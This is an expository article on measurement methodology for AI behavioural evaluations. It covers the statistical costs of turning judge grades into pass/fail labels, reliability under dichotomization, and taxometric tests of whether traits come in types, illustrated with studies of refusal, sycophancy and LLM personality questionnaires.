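# Types, Cut-offs and Continuous Scores in Measuring AI Dispositions

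## What it means to measure a disposition by type, cut-off or score

A disposition is an AI model's tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, such as refusing dangerous requests or flattering the user. Evaluators can't observe a disposition directly, so they give a language model a set of prompts and infer the tendency from its outputs. They can then report it as a type ("a sycophantic model"), as a pass or fail against a cut-off, or as a score on a scale. These reports can leave readers with quite different beliefs about the model, even when they are based on the same outputs.

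Psychologists and statisticians have argued about this choice for decades, mostly when measuring people. They disagree about dichotomizing, which means turning a graded score into two categories by dividing it at one point, called the cut-off.

### The basic terms

In statistics, a disposition is a latent variable, a quantity that researchers infer from several observed indicators. For a language model, the indicators are its responses to individual prompts. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) point out in *Machine Psychometrics* that a model may refuse a harmful request in one wording and comply after a minor change. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model tends to refuse.

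Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Validity is the degree to which the measurement captures what its makers want it to capture. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that high validity requires high reliability, but reliability does not guarantee validity. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. Some of the questionnaire's statements point towards a trait such as neuroticism ("I worry about things") and others point away from it ("I keep my cool"). In an extreme case, five of the models gave the same number for every statement, so their answers were perfectly consistent but carried no information about worry.

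To separate the trait from habits of this kind, Meyer and colleagues wrote each answer x as a sum:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the latent trait, and k is +1 for a statement that points towards the trait and −1 for one that points away. The term b is a bias towards one end of the scale regardless of the statement, and ε is noise. The trait's contribution changes sign between the two kinds of statement, but the bias does not. Half the difference between the average answers to the two kinds therefore estimates the trait (as a distance from the midpoint), and half their sum, minus the midpoint, estimates the bias. Bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, so much of what looked like personality was a tendency to answer high or low. Among some 21,000 people, it accounted for 9–16%.

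The evidence that models have stable dispositions is thinner than everyday talk of model "character" suggests. *Machine individuality* (2026) analyzed 74.9 million word ratings by ten open-weight models and put genuine idiosyncrasy at 16.9% on average, ranging from 4.8% to 34.0% across the kinds of rating. *EigenBench* (2025), a benchmark of models' values, ran five models under five different persona instructions. The model explained 21% of the variance in scores and the persona 79%. That split depends on how much the personas differ, and some, such as "taoist" and "corporate", differ quite a lot. Still, it is a reason to report the instructions a model was given when it was labelled.

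Most of these evaluations rely on a judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs against written instructions. The judge itself can be unreliable. In Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* (2025), two judges labeled the same responses to harmful prompts and agreed 89.1% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.62.

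Judges can use several kinds of scale. The simplest has two categories, such as harmful and harmless. Larsen used ordered grades: refuse, partial, comply. Ordered grades show which response goes further but not by how much. A continuous score, such as a harm grade from 0 to 100, also gives distances, provided that ten points mean about the same everywhere on the scale. (With a language model as judge, this is an assumption that somebody ought to check.)

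A two-category label can also represent something that varies by degree. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, give the example of a single question on a mathematics test. The answer is right or wrong, but the knowledge behind it is a matter of degree.

### Where the cut falls: response, prompt or model

An evaluator can apply a cut-off to a single response ("this answer is harmful"), to a prompt ("the model refuses this") or to a whole model ("a safe model"). People often switch between these levels without noticing.

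Suppose one model answers three prompts four times each, with some randomness in its answers, and a judge grades every answer for harm from 0 to 100. The evaluator sets one rule each for responses, prompts and the model. A response is harmful if its grade is 50 or more. The model fails a prompt if more than half of its responses to it are harmful. The model is "safe" if it fails fewer than half of the prompts. The behavior rate in the table is the share of responses in a category, here the harmful one.

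| Prompt | Grades of the four responses | Mean grade | Harmful responses | Behavior rate | Verdict on the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 8, 41, 49 | 25 | 0 of 4 | 0% | pass |
| B | 3, 12, 34, 51 | 25 | 1 of 4 | 25% | pass |
| C | 44, 52, 64, 96 | 64 | 3 of 4 | 75% | fail |

Cutting the responses at 50 erases the difference between a 52 and a 96, and the 47 points between the mildest and the worst answer to prompt A. The 49 under prompt A and the 51 under prompt B fall into opposite categories, though the judge might well swap their grades on a second reading. As a result, prompts A and B have different behavior rates despite identical mean grades. MacCallum and colleagues illustrate the same pattern with four people, A to D, along a bell curve. A median split treats persons A and B as equal but B and C as different, although B is closer to C than to A.

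Applying a second cut-off to each prompt removes the difference between A and B, since both pass. This difference may be the one that matters to a user, because prompt B produces a harmful answer one time in four and anybody can send it four times. Prompt C would get the same verdict if all four of its responses had been harmful.

This model failed one prompt out of three, so its model-level label is "safe". A model with twelve grades of zero would get the same label, even though this model's average grade was 38.

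### A rate built from yes/no labels is continuous

An evaluator can apply a cut-off at one level without having to use categories at the next. Each response in the table has a yes/no label, but the behavior rates are 0%, 25% and 75%. A rate based on four responses can take five possible values, and one based on twenty can take twenty-one. The probability that these rates estimate can take any value between 0 and 1.

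MacCallum and colleagues derive this from the classical theory of measurement, in which the true score is the average over endlessly many repetitions. Let the label be 1 when the grade X exceeds the cut-off c, and 0 otherwise. The average of endlessly many such labels is the probability that X exceeds c. If the grades for a prompt scatter in a bell curve around a true grade T with standard deviation σ, then

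true score of the label = P(X > c | T) = Φ((T − c)/σ)

where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a given point. Take a cut-off of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. Prompts with true grades of 20, 30 and 40 then have long-run behavior rates of about 7%, 16% and 31%. All of them lie below the cut-off, and the rates still put them in the right order.

A behavior rate gives a graded measure only if the model's answers vary. If a model gives almost the same answer every time, σ is close to zero and the rate goes to 0% or 100%. Real models can come close to this. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models for advice on everyday dilemmas, twenty times per dilemma. Even where ten human annotators were evenly divided, on average more than 91% of a model's answers favored the same action. A behavior rate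 also measures only how often responses cross the cut-off, not how far, so four answers at 51 produce the same 100% rate as four answers at 96.

The same study sorts results into categories at some levels and not at others. Each of its 2,262 scenarios offers two actions, one of which expresses a trait such as empathy or impulsiveness. A judge assigns each free-form answer to one of the actions, or to a neutral category if the model declines. The twenty answers to each scenario then give a rate for that scenario. In one analysis, Taubenfeld and colleagues subtract this rate from the human rate without cutting either. In another, they cut both rates at 50%, check whether the model and the human majority are on the same side, and average the results over scenarios, which turns them back into a percentage for each model. On that measure, some frontier models recommend the opposite of a strong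 human consensus in 15–20% of cases.

The cut-off at 50% hides the size of the gap between a model and people. If 55% of people and 100% of a model's answers favor an action, the two count as being on the same side, despite a gap of 45 percentage points. The study sensibly limits the same-side measure to scenarios in which people largely agree. Even there, a model that gives the consensus advice 55% of the time counts the same as one that always gives it.

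Whether a model counts as refusing a prompt can depend heavily on the rule used to classify the prompt. Larsen ran 876 harmful prompts through four mid-sized models, twenty times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is). Between 18% and 28% of prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label across the twenty runs. One request for copyrighted text got 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, so it makes little sense to ask whether the model refuses that request.

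Larsen also applies a looser rule, which counts a prompt as unstable only if its most common label covers fewer than 16 of the 20 responses. By that rule, 6.7% to 12.0% of prompts are unstable, less than half the figure that the stricter rule gives for the same outputs. Judge noise also causes some of the flips. For one model at temperature zero, it alone explains at least 9 of 81.

### Real types and convenient categories

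Whether a trait comes in types is a separate question from whether it is useful to report it in categories, though people often confuse the two. The psychologist Paul Meehl used the word taxon for a real category, whose members differ from non-members in kind and not only in degree. Whether "sycophantic models" form a taxon is a question of fact about models, but whether a safety report should have a column headed "sycophantic: yes/no" depends on who reads the report and what they have to decide. Using terms from personality research, MacCallum and colleagues distinguish a type that is a mere label for a region of a scale from one that is a distinctive form.

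Whether a trait has real types does not by itself determine whether a category or a score is useful. High blood pressure is the usual example of a category without a taxon. It is the upper end of a continuous distribution, as *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* notes in a discussion of psychiatric diagnosis, but the diagnosis is useful because doctors must decide whether to treat a patient. Smoking is closer to the opposite case. A large share of people smoke no cigarettes, so there really are two groups, but a yes/no variable loses the difference between smoking two cigarettes a day and forty.

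If a disposition is a real category, the cut-off should find its boundary. A continuous trait has no such boundary, so the cut-off needs a justification from outside the scale, as *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* argues for psychiatric traits. For an AI model, that justification might be the harm that results when the model shows the behavior at a given rate, or the benefits lost by withholding a release.

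Splitting a sample at its median cannot show whether a disposition comes in distinct types, because the split produces two equal groups from any data. To find out, researchers need taxometric analysis, a family of statistical procedures that test whether a latent variable is categorical or continuous.

The best argument for categories is that decisions are categorical. Sonuga‐Barke (2022), in *‘If it don't fit, don't force it?’*, asks whether dimensional systems add value for clinicians if real clinical decisions are categorical anyway. A company deciding whether to release a model is in the same position. This argument supports applying a cut-off once, when the decision is made, but not categorising every response and prompt beforehand. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, written for medical researchers, similarly says that grouping can help to present data, notably in tables,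 but is unnecessary for statistical analysis. Splitting a scale can also create the false impression that hidden groups exist, which Preacher and Rucker list among its costs.

### Where the concern came from

Before computers, test builders dichotomized scores to save arithmetic, and they usually corrected their correlations for it afterwards. In *The Cost of Dichotomization* (1983), Cohen suspected that psychologists had inherited the habit without the reason. He calculated that a variable cut at its mean explains only about 64% of the variance it explained before. Meehl thought that some real types exist, argued in 1992 that only data could show which, and saw little value in types made by cutting a scale. These warnings had a limited effect. MacCallum and colleagues reviewed 958 articles published in three psychology journals from 1998 to 2000 and found 110 that dichotomized a measured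 variable, only a fifth of which gave any justification. In AI evaluation, safety benchmarks commonly sent each harmful prompt once and recorded a refusal or a compliance, which merges the response and the prompt into a single yes or no. Judges that grade from 0 to 100 later made finer scores easy to obtain, but researchers often cut these as well. In work on emergent misalignment (broad misbehavior that appears after training on a narrow task), for example, a fixed cut-off on the judge's grade determines which responses count as misaligned.

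## How much information a cut-off discards

When scores follow a bell curve, the amount of information a cut-off discards depends on where it falls. A cut through the middle loses about a third, while one that separates the worst 1% of responses from the rest loses more than nine tenths.

### The loss for a bell-shaped score

Suppose a score X follows a bell curve and has a correlation of ρ with another quantity Y. For example, X might be a harm grade and Y a measure of how strongly the prompt pushes for a harmful answer. If an evaluator replaces X with a label D, which is 1 if X exceeds the cut-off and 0 otherwise, D will correlate less strongly with Y than X did.

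Vargha, Rudas and colleagues (1996), in *Dichotomization, Partial Correlation, and Conditional Independence*, calculate how much less for a cut at the median, and similar steps work for a cut anywhere. Here X and Y are measured in standard deviations from their means, p is the share of scores above the cut, and h is the height of the bell curve at the cut.

1. X averages zero, so the covariance of X and D is the average of X times D. Only scores above the cut contribute to this average, and for a bell curve it comes to exactly h.
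2. The standard deviation of X is 1 and that of D is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the covariance by both gives the correlation between the score and its own label, h/√(p(1 − p)).
3. Y equals ρX plus a remainder that is independent of X. The label depends only on X, so it is independent of the remainder too, and it correlates with Y only through X.

The result is

correlation of D with Y = ρ × h/√(p(1 − p))

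At the median, h is 0.399 and √(p(1 − p)) is 0.5, so the factor is 0.80. A correlation of 0.40 becomes 0.32.

Squaring the factor gives the share of explained variance, here called "information", that remains after the cut. It is also roughly the share of the sample that would have given the same chance of detecting the correlation if the evaluator had kept the scores. In an example from MacCallum and colleagues, with 50 people and a true correlation of 0.40, a median cut lowers that chance from 84% to 63%. Uncut scores from 32 people would also have given a 63% chance, so the cut is equivalent to discarding 36% of the sample.

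The table applies the formula to more extreme cuts. The last column shows how many yes/no labels an evaluator needs to detect a weak relationship as reliably as with 100 graded responses.

| Share above the cut | Factor for the correlation | Information that remains | Labels needed to match 100 grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 64% | 157 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 49% | 204 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 34% | 292 |
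| 5% | 0.47 | 22% | 447 |
| 1% | 0.27 | 7% | 1,394 |

These are averages over many samples, and in a single sample a cut can appear to help. MacCallum and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples of 50 people with a true correlation of 0.30. The correlation went up by chance after a median split in 24% of them, compared with 4% when each sample had 300 people. A researcher who tries the analysis both ways might easily conclude that the cut has reduced the noise in the data.

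### Rare misbehavior

The bottom rows of the table matter most for safety, because evaluators often look for behavior that a model shows in one response out of a hundred. With a cut-off at that point, 99 of every 100 labels are identical, and each shows only that the response was not among the worst 1%.

Suppose a new version of a model gives slightly more harmful answers, raising the average harmfulness grade by a fifth of a standard deviation. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing average grades takes about 390 responses from each version. If the evaluator instead labels responses as harmful only when they pass a cut-off set at the worst 1% of the old version's responses, the share labeled harmful rises from 1% to about 1.7%, and detecting that rise takes about 4,550 responses from each version.

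Extra responses are often easy to collect, so an evaluator may be able to make up for the lost information that way, but extra models are harder to get. A study of whether larger models are more sycophantic, for example, might have 50 models to work with. If the evaluator labels the top 10% of them "sycophantic" and drops the scores, the study has about as much information as one that kept the scores for 17 models.

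Keeping the grades reduces the sample size an evaluator needs only under the strong assumption that mild and severe responses reflect the same disposition. If a model's mildly rude answers are unrelated to its readiness to help with a weapon, grading the rudeness finely won't help estimate the danger. Counting severe responses doesn't require this assumption, so an evaluator who only wants to know how often a model does something terrible may have to count them and collect the larger sample.

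### The loss of reliability

In classical measurement theory, applying a cut-off to a noisy score makes it less reliable. The theory therefore contradicts a common defense of cut-offs, that the grades are too noisy to trust in detail but good enough to tell high from low. MacCallum and colleagues often heard this defense from other researchers.

Suppose that a judge grades the same responses twice and the two sets of grades correlate at 0.80. An evaluator cuts both sets at their medians. For two bell-shaped scores with a correlation of ρ, the probability that a response falls above both medians is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π, with the arcsine in radians. The probability that it falls below both is the same. Subtracting the share of responses that change sides from the share that stay on the same side gives the correlation between the two sets of labels, which statisticians call phi:

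phi = (2/π) × arcsin(ρ)

For ρ = 0.80, phi is about 0.59. About one response in five gets a different label the second time.

In 1983, Cohen assumed that cutting both variables applies the factor of 0.80 twice, shrinking any correlation to 64% of its size. Vargha and colleagues traced this mistake to a textbook from 1940. The assumption can't be right, because two identical scores still correlate perfectly after both have the same cut. The error is tiny for weak correlations, but for a correlation of 0.90, Cohen's method gives 0.57 and the correct formula gives 0.71. The correction therefore matters for reliability, since repeated measurements of the same thing usually correlate highly.

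MacCallum and colleagues also measured the loss in simulations of 10,000 people at each level of reliability. In one version, they took the long-run behavior rate as the label's true score and doubted that a simple formula existed for this case. The arcsine formula fits it well, since reliability in this sense is the correlation between two parallel sets of labels.

| Reliability of the grades | After a median cut, by the formula | After a median cut, in the simulation by MacCallum and colleagues |
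|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

They also tried two other definitions of the true score, and under both, a reliability of 0.80 falls further, to about 0.50.

Extreme cuts do more damage here too. If two gradings correlate at 0.80 and the evaluator flags the top 5% in each, phi is about 0.47, and only half of the responses flagged in the first grading are flagged again in the second. With the top 1%, phi is about 0.37 and fewer than four in ten are flagged again. A list of a model's "worst responses" can therefore change a lot from one grading to the next, even with a judge that most people would consider fairly reliable. (This is one reason why agreement between two judges can look poor on labels and decent on grades.)

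### Three, four or five grades

Most of the loss disappears with a few more categories. If each response gets the average score of its category, the share of the original variance that remains is a measure of the information kept. For a bell curve it grows like this:

| Number of grades | Information kept with the best boundaries | Information kept with groups of equal size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 64% |
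| 3 | 81% | 79% |
| 4 | 88% | 86% |
| 5 | 92% | 90% |

Using three grades instead of two recovers almost half of the information a median cut loses, and each further grade recovers less than the one before. Altman and Royston, in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, likewise say that the loss can be quite small with four or five groups, although this complicates the analysis.

In *Beyond the median split* (2015), the statistician Andrew Gelman recommends that researchers who want a simple comparison divide their scores into three groups, coded −1, 0 and 1, so that readers can compare the top group with the bottom one. This works best when each outer group contains about 27% of the scores. Gelman still prefers the uncut scores when efficiency is all that matters.

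Gary McClelland, a psychologist who has written against median splits for years, objected that Gelman had overstated the efficiency of three groups. In a letter that Gelman published as *Gary McClelland agrees with me that dichotomizing continuous variables is a bad idea* (2015), McClelland showed that comparing the outer groups becomes less efficient as the correlation between the two variables strengthens. He considered the difference trivial for correlations below 0.5, which cover most of social science, and agreed that three groups are better than two if somebody insists on grouping.

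Where the boundaries fall matters a great deal for rare behavior. An evaluator who worries about severe harm might use three grades: "severe" for the worst 1% of responses, "harmful" for the next 4%, and "fine" for everything else. On a bell curve, these grades keep only 23% of the information, barely more than a single cut at 5%, because 95% of the responses still share one grade. Moving the 1% boundary to the median raises this to 73%. So if mild and severe responses do reflect one disposition, a judge's instructions should use some grades to distinguish among ordinary responses, even though this may feel wasteful to the person writing them.

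### The loss in real data

The formulas assume bell curves, which real measurements don't follow exactly. The largest comparison using real measurements comes from psychiatry, where researchers can describe the same disorder with a diagnosis or a score. In *The reliability and validity of discrete and continuous measures of psychopathology* (2011), Markon, Chmielewski and Miller report two meta-analyses, one of reliability and one of validity, covering 58 studies and 59,575 participants. They estimate that switching from a discrete to a continuous measure increases reliability by 15% and validity by 37%. The advantage appeared across types of samples and forms of psychopathology, with little evidence of exceptions. For typical effects, the gain in validity cuts the required sample almost in half.

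Under the formula, undoing a median cut should increase a correlation by 25%, and undoing a cut that separates the top quarter should increase it by 36%. Diagnoses usually apply to a minority of people, so the 37% gain in validity is about what one would expect.

The gain in reliability is smaller than the 36% the formula predicts for going from 0.59 back to 0.80. One possible reason is that a diagnosis often depends on more than a cut-off on a questionnaire score. A clinician may weigh several kinds of evidence before choosing a category, which could make the category more stable than one set by a cut-off alone.

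Altman and Royston give an example from medicine. Researchers predicted the outcome for patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease, from their level of bilirubin, a substance that builds up in the blood when the liver fails. A carefully developed model that kept bilirubin as a continuous variable explained 31% more of the variability than one that split it at the median. The bell-curve formula would have predicted 57% more, so the loss was smaller than expected, but a single example can't show whether that is typical.

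A median split also makes studies hard to compare, as Altman and Royston point out, because each sample has its own median. An evaluator who called the upper half of a batch of models "deceptive" would have the same problem, since a model could lose the label if more deceptive models joined the batch.

None of this evidence is about language models. The effect should have the same direction for them, because it comes from discarding informative differences between scores. Its size will depend on how the judge's grades are distributed.

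### The defense of median splits

Some researchers accept these calculations but still think a median split can be reasonable. *Toward a more nuanced understanding of the statistical properties of a median split* (Iacobucci, Posavac and colleagues, 2015) defends it for a common type of experiment, in which researchers randomly assign people to conditions, measure one trait and divide the people into high and low groups. The paper argues that group averages are easier to explain than regression lines, and that many researchers think in terms of groups anyway.

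They weren't very worried about lost power. They wrote that a researcher can draw a larger sample and that journals don't publish null results, so missed effects pose "no material risk to science". They worried more about false positives. Earlier work had shown that cutting two correlated predictors at once can produce an effect that doesn't exist, and many methodologists had concluded that nobody should use median splits.

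Iacobucci and colleagues simulated 375 combinations of sample size and correlations, with 10,000 samples for each, and split one of two predictors at its median. When the predictors didn't correlate, the coefficient of the split predictor fell from 0.300 to 0.240, and the other predictor's coefficient stayed the same. When the predictors correlated at 0.5, the other predictor's coefficient rose from 0.199 to 0.242. Random assignment usually keeps the measured trait and the experimental condition almost uncorrelated, and they found no false effects in a second simulation of this design. They concluded that under these conditions a median split is "absolutely as good as" a continuous variable.

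This conclusion is stronger than the results support. The drop from 0.300 to 0.240 is a factor of 0.80, which is the loss the formula predicts for the split variable. The simulations show only that splitting one variable doesn't create false effects for another variable that is uncorrelated with it.

Their check on other distributions is also hard to interpret. They repeated the simulation with scores of different shapes and reported almost no difference between the graded and split versions for two of them, a uniform distribution (−0.003) and one made by squaring the scores (−0.001). But a median cut on a uniform score multiplies the correlation by 0.87, which should produce a visible loss unless the effect was already close to zero. If they squared scores that were symmetric around zero, this would have removed the linear relationship with the outcome and left nothing for the split to weaken.

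Two groups of critics replied in the same journal. McClelland, Lynch and colleagues, in *Median splits, Type II errors, and false–positive consumer psychology* (2015), disputed the conceptual arguments and reported technical errors in the simulations. Rucker, McShane and Preacher, in *A researcher's guide to regression, discretization, and median splits of continuous variables* (2015), recommended regression on the continuous scores even when the predictors are uncorrelated, because it avoids the drawbacks of splitting altogether. Iacobucci and colleagues answered in *The median split* (2015) that neither reply threatened their findings, and that median splits are perfectly acceptable when independent variables are uncorrelated.

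The two sides partly mean different things by "acceptable". The defenders mean that the method doesn't produce false positives, and the critics mean that it doesn't waste data. For AI evaluations the critics have the better case, because the argument about null results fails there. A company that compares a new model with the old one and finds no significant increase in harm may well publish that result and release the model. A cut-off that makes real differences harder to detect makes this reassuring result more likely.

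The argument about communication is better, but it doesn't require a cut in the analysis. In his letter to Gelman, McClelland describes how to report a difference between groups without one. The researcher fits a regression line to the uncut scores, uses it to predict the outcome for an average member of the high group and an average member of the low group, and reports the difference between the predictions. This estimates the same thing as comparing the two group averages, but with less noise. McClelland adds that the two estimates will seldom agree exactly, which lets a researcher who computes both report the more convenient one.

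### When a cut costs little

When a disposition really has two types, a cut can lose little information, or even predict better than a simple analysis of the scores. Suppose that two types of model are equally common, that their average scores are four within-type standard deviations apart, and that only the type matters for what the evaluator wants to predict. A cut halfway between the averages puts 2% of the models in the wrong group. The label then accounts for 91% of the variance in type, compared with 80% for the raw score in a linear analysis, because the variation within each type is noise. If the types are only two standard deviations apart, the label loses its advantage and accounts for 47%, compared with 50% for the score.

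MacCallum and colleagues accept this kind of exception, but only if a taxometric analysis supports the existence of the types and a clear point on the scale separates them. They add that a cut will still misclassify some cases and lose any real differences within each group.

A true threshold effect is another exception. Suppose a company's filter blocks every response with a harm grade above 70. Whether a user sees a response then depends only on which side of 70 its grade falls, so a label cut at 70 keeps all the relevant information. If the grades were bell-shaped and the threshold were at the median, a linear analysis of the uncut grades would capture only 64% of what the label captures.

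The evaluator has to know where the threshold is, though. If the threshold is at the median but the evaluator cuts off the top 30%, the label captures 43%, which is worse than the linear analysis. Keeping the scores is safer when the threshold's location is uncertain, because the evaluator can plot them and fit a step or a curve. A label with two values can't reveal the shape of a relationship. *Why Quantitative Variables Should Not Be Recoded as Categorical* reproduces five very different scatterplots that all become the same two-by-two table after a cut at zero, and that table suggests no relationship.

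Researchers disagree about whether to dichotomize when a relationship is curved or the scores are heavily skewed. *Breaking up is Hard to Do* (2002) treats these as the only two situations that justify it. MacCallum and colleagues would rather transform the scores or fit a curve, and they accept a cut mainly where many scores pile up at one extreme. Even then, they prefer regression methods designed for such data if the variation among the remaining scores matters. Their position seems sounder for curved relationships, because a cut hides the curve without correcting for it.

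### Judge scores that pile up at the ends

The bell-curve figures hold approximately for many other distributions. MacCallum and colleagues cite Cohen's view that departures from normality change the figures only slightly unless there is extreme skew or a similar problem. They thought such problems were probably uncommon in social science, but they may be more common in AI evaluation, since a judge that grades everyday responses for harm could easily give nearly all of them a zero.

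An evaluator who has the grades doesn't need to assume any particular curve. The share of the variance that a cut keeps is

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)²/s²

where m₁ and m₀ are the average grades above and below the cut and s² is the variance of all the grades. This is the squared correlation between the grades and the labels, so any statistics program can compute it in one line.

Suppose that a judge gives 90% of responses a zero and that the other 10% are spread evenly between 50 and 100. A cut at 50 keeps 96% of the variance, because almost all the variation in these grades is between zero and nonzero scores. The bell-curve table gives 34% for a cut at the top 10%, so it would be badly misleading here. A cut at 90 would label only 2% of the responses as harmful and keep 30% of the variance, which is more than the 12% for a bell curve but still loses most of it.

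A small loss by this formula doesn't show that the labels are informative, because the grades themselves may be poor. If a judge gives zero to both a firm refusal and a reply that hints at how to get around the refusal, the difference between them is lost before anyone applies a cut-off. The formula also uses the distances on the judge's scale as given, so it treats the step from 0 to 50 as ten times as large as the step from 95 to 100. If the smaller step separates general advice from working instructions, a cut-off at 50 could keep 96% of the variance and lose the distinction that matters most.

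## Testing whether a trait comes in types

A cut-off does little harm when it separates two real groups, so an evaluator would want to know whether such groups exist. A histogram of the scores is a poor way to find out. If two equally large groups have bell-shaped scores and their averages are two standard deviations apart, the combined histogram has only one hump. A histogram can also have two humps when there are no groups, for example because a judge gives many 20s and 80s but almost no 50s.

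Taxometric analysis looks at how several indicators of the same trait relate to each other. Meehl started developing it in the 1960s to test his theory that people vulnerable to schizophrenia form a distinct group. By convention, the higher-scoring group is called the taxon, and everyone else is the complement.

### Why mixing two groups creates a correlation

*Taxometrics* (Ruscio, 2015) illustrates Meehl's idea with height, voice pitch and sensitivity to nonverbal cues. Among women alone or men alone, voice pitch and nonverbal sensitivity are unrelated. But women tend to score higher than men on both, so the two measures correlate in any group that contains both sexes. They vary together most in groups where the numbers of men and women are closest to equal.

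The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a share p of a sample belongs to the taxon, and that taxon members score higher on two indicators, x and y, by Dx and Dy on average. Let T be 1 for a taxon member and 0 for anybody else. Then

x = a + Dx × T + e

y = b + Dy × T + f

where a and b are the complement's averages, and e and f are individual differences within the groups. If e and f are unrelated to each other and to T, the two indicators have only T in common. Their covariance is therefore Dx × Dy times the variance of T, which is p(1 − p) because T is a yes/no variable:

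covariance of x and y = p(1 − p) × Dx × Dy

If the groups differ by 2 standard deviations on both indicators, the covariance is 0.25 × 2 × 2 = 1.0 for an even mix. It falls to 0.09 × 2 × 2 = 0.36 where one group makes up 10%, and to 0.04 where it makes up 1%. (Indicators often correlate a little within the groups as well. The average within-group covariance, weighted by the size of the groups, then adds to this figure.)

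### Three ways to look for a taxon

Nobody knows in advance who belongs to the taxon, so researchers can't vary the mix directly. They can sort the cases by one indicator, because taxon members will be rare at the low end and common at the high end. MAXCOV (short for maximum covariance) does this with at least three indicators:

1. Sort the cases by one indicator, called the input.
2. Divide the sorted cases into slices, such as tenths.
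3. Within each slice, calculate the covariance of two other indicators, called the outputs.
4. Plot these covariances against the input, then repeat the procedure with another indicator as the input.

The table shows this calculation for two invented populations. One has two equally large groups that differ by 2 standard deviations on each of three indicators. The other has a single bell-shaped trait, and each indicator is the trait plus independent noise. In both populations, every indicator has a variance of 2 and every pair of indicators correlates at 0.5, so we can't distinguish them using a table of correlations.

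| Input score, as distance from the average | Share of taxon members, if there are two groups | Covariance of the outputs, two groups | Covariance of the outputs, continuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 12% | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| +1 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| +2 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.50 |

The graph peaks if the trait divides into two groups. If the trait is continuous, the graph is flat because the outputs still share the trait at every level of the input.

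MAXEIG (maximum eigenvalue) extends MAXCOV to more than two outputs. It uses overlapping slices, called windows, which typically share 90% of their cases with their neighbors. In each window, the researcher arranges the covariances of the outputs in a matrix, replaces the variances on the diagonal with zeros, and takes the largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the outputs vary together. With two outputs, this is the size of their covariance. MAXCOV and MAXEIG give almost the same results, so researchers now run only one of them.

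MAMBAC (mean above minus below a cut) needs only two indicators, an input and an output. The researcher sorts the cases by the input, makes a cut near the low end, and subtracts the average output below the cut from the average above it. The researcher repeats this at successively higher cuts and plots the differences. A taxon gives a peak near the cut that best separates the groups. A continuum gives a bowl-shaped curve, because a cut near either end isolates a few extreme cases whose average is far from that of the rest. In the two populations above, a cut at the median gives a difference of 1.37 for the groups and 1.13 for the continuum. When the cut moves to the top 10%, the difference falls to 1.09 for the groups and rises to 1.38 for the continuum.

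L-Mode (latent mode) combines all the indicators into one score by factor analysis, without making any cuts, and plots the distribution of that score. The distribution should have two humps for a taxon and one for a continuum. This can work where the histogram of a single indicator fails. If four indicators each separate the groups by 2 standard deviations, their sum separates them by 4, which is enough for two clear humps.

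Meehl wanted researchers to trust a result only when procedures that work in different ways all produce it. Each procedure except L-Mode gives many curves when there are several indicators. For example, four indicators give twelve MAMBAC curves, one for each choice of input and output indicator, and researchers usually average them.

### Comparing the curves with simulated data

Real curves seldom look like the ideal ones, especially when the taxon is small. If the taxon in the example made up 10% of the population, the even mix would occur among the top 6% of input scores, so a MAXCOV plot with ten slices would rise to the last slice without coming down again.

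A continuum can also produce the same picture when the indicators are skewed, with most cases bunched at the low end and a long tail of high scores. Ruscio explains that the output indicators then have a wider range in the higher slices, so their covariance rises even without a taxon. This skew is common in clinical research, where most people report few symptoms, and a judge's harm grades may well be skewed in the same way.

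In 2007, John Ruscio and two colleagues proposed comparing each curve with curves from simulated data that match the real indicators' distributions and correlations, including any skew. The researcher creates two artificial populations, one in which the trait is continuous and one with two groups. To create the two-group population, the researcher first has to guess which real cases belong to the taxon. *The Latent Structure of Autistic Traits*, for example, used a questionnaire score of 32 or more. The researcher then draws samples of the same size as the real one from both populations and runs the same procedures on them. A typical recent analysis, *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms*, used populations of 100,000 cases and drew 100 samples from each.

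The comparison curve fit index (CCFI) measures which kind of simulated curve is closer to the real one. For each kind, the researcher takes the vertical distance between the real curve and the average simulated curve at every point, squares these distances, averages them and takes the square root. If the result is Fdim for the continuum and Fcat for the two groups, then

CCFI = Fdim / (Fdim + Fcat)

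A CCFI of 0 means the real curve matches the continuum curve perfectly, 1 means it matches the two-group curve perfectly, and 0.5 means it fits both equally well. A real curve with a typical distance of 0.3 from the continuum curve and 0.1 from the two-group curve has a CCFI of 0.75. Researchers average the index across the procedures and draw no conclusion from values near the middle, usually those between 0.45 and 0.55 or, more cautiously, between 0.40 and 0.60.

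The index works very well on simulated data. *Using the Comparison Curve Fix Index (CCFI) in Taxometric Analyses* (Ruscio, Carney and colleagues, 2017) describes a test on 100,000 samples, half with groups and half without. The index classified 92.3% of samples correctly when calculated from MAXEIG alone, and 98.0% when averaged across several procedures. Setting aside the 5.2% of samples with index values between 0.45 and 0.55 raised the accuracy to 99.4%.

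Ruscio and Wang (2022), in *Taxometric Analysis*, work through four artificial data sets whose structure they know. The difficult sets have skewed indicators with only six possible values, and the difficult two-group set also has a smaller sample and indicators that correlate within the groups.

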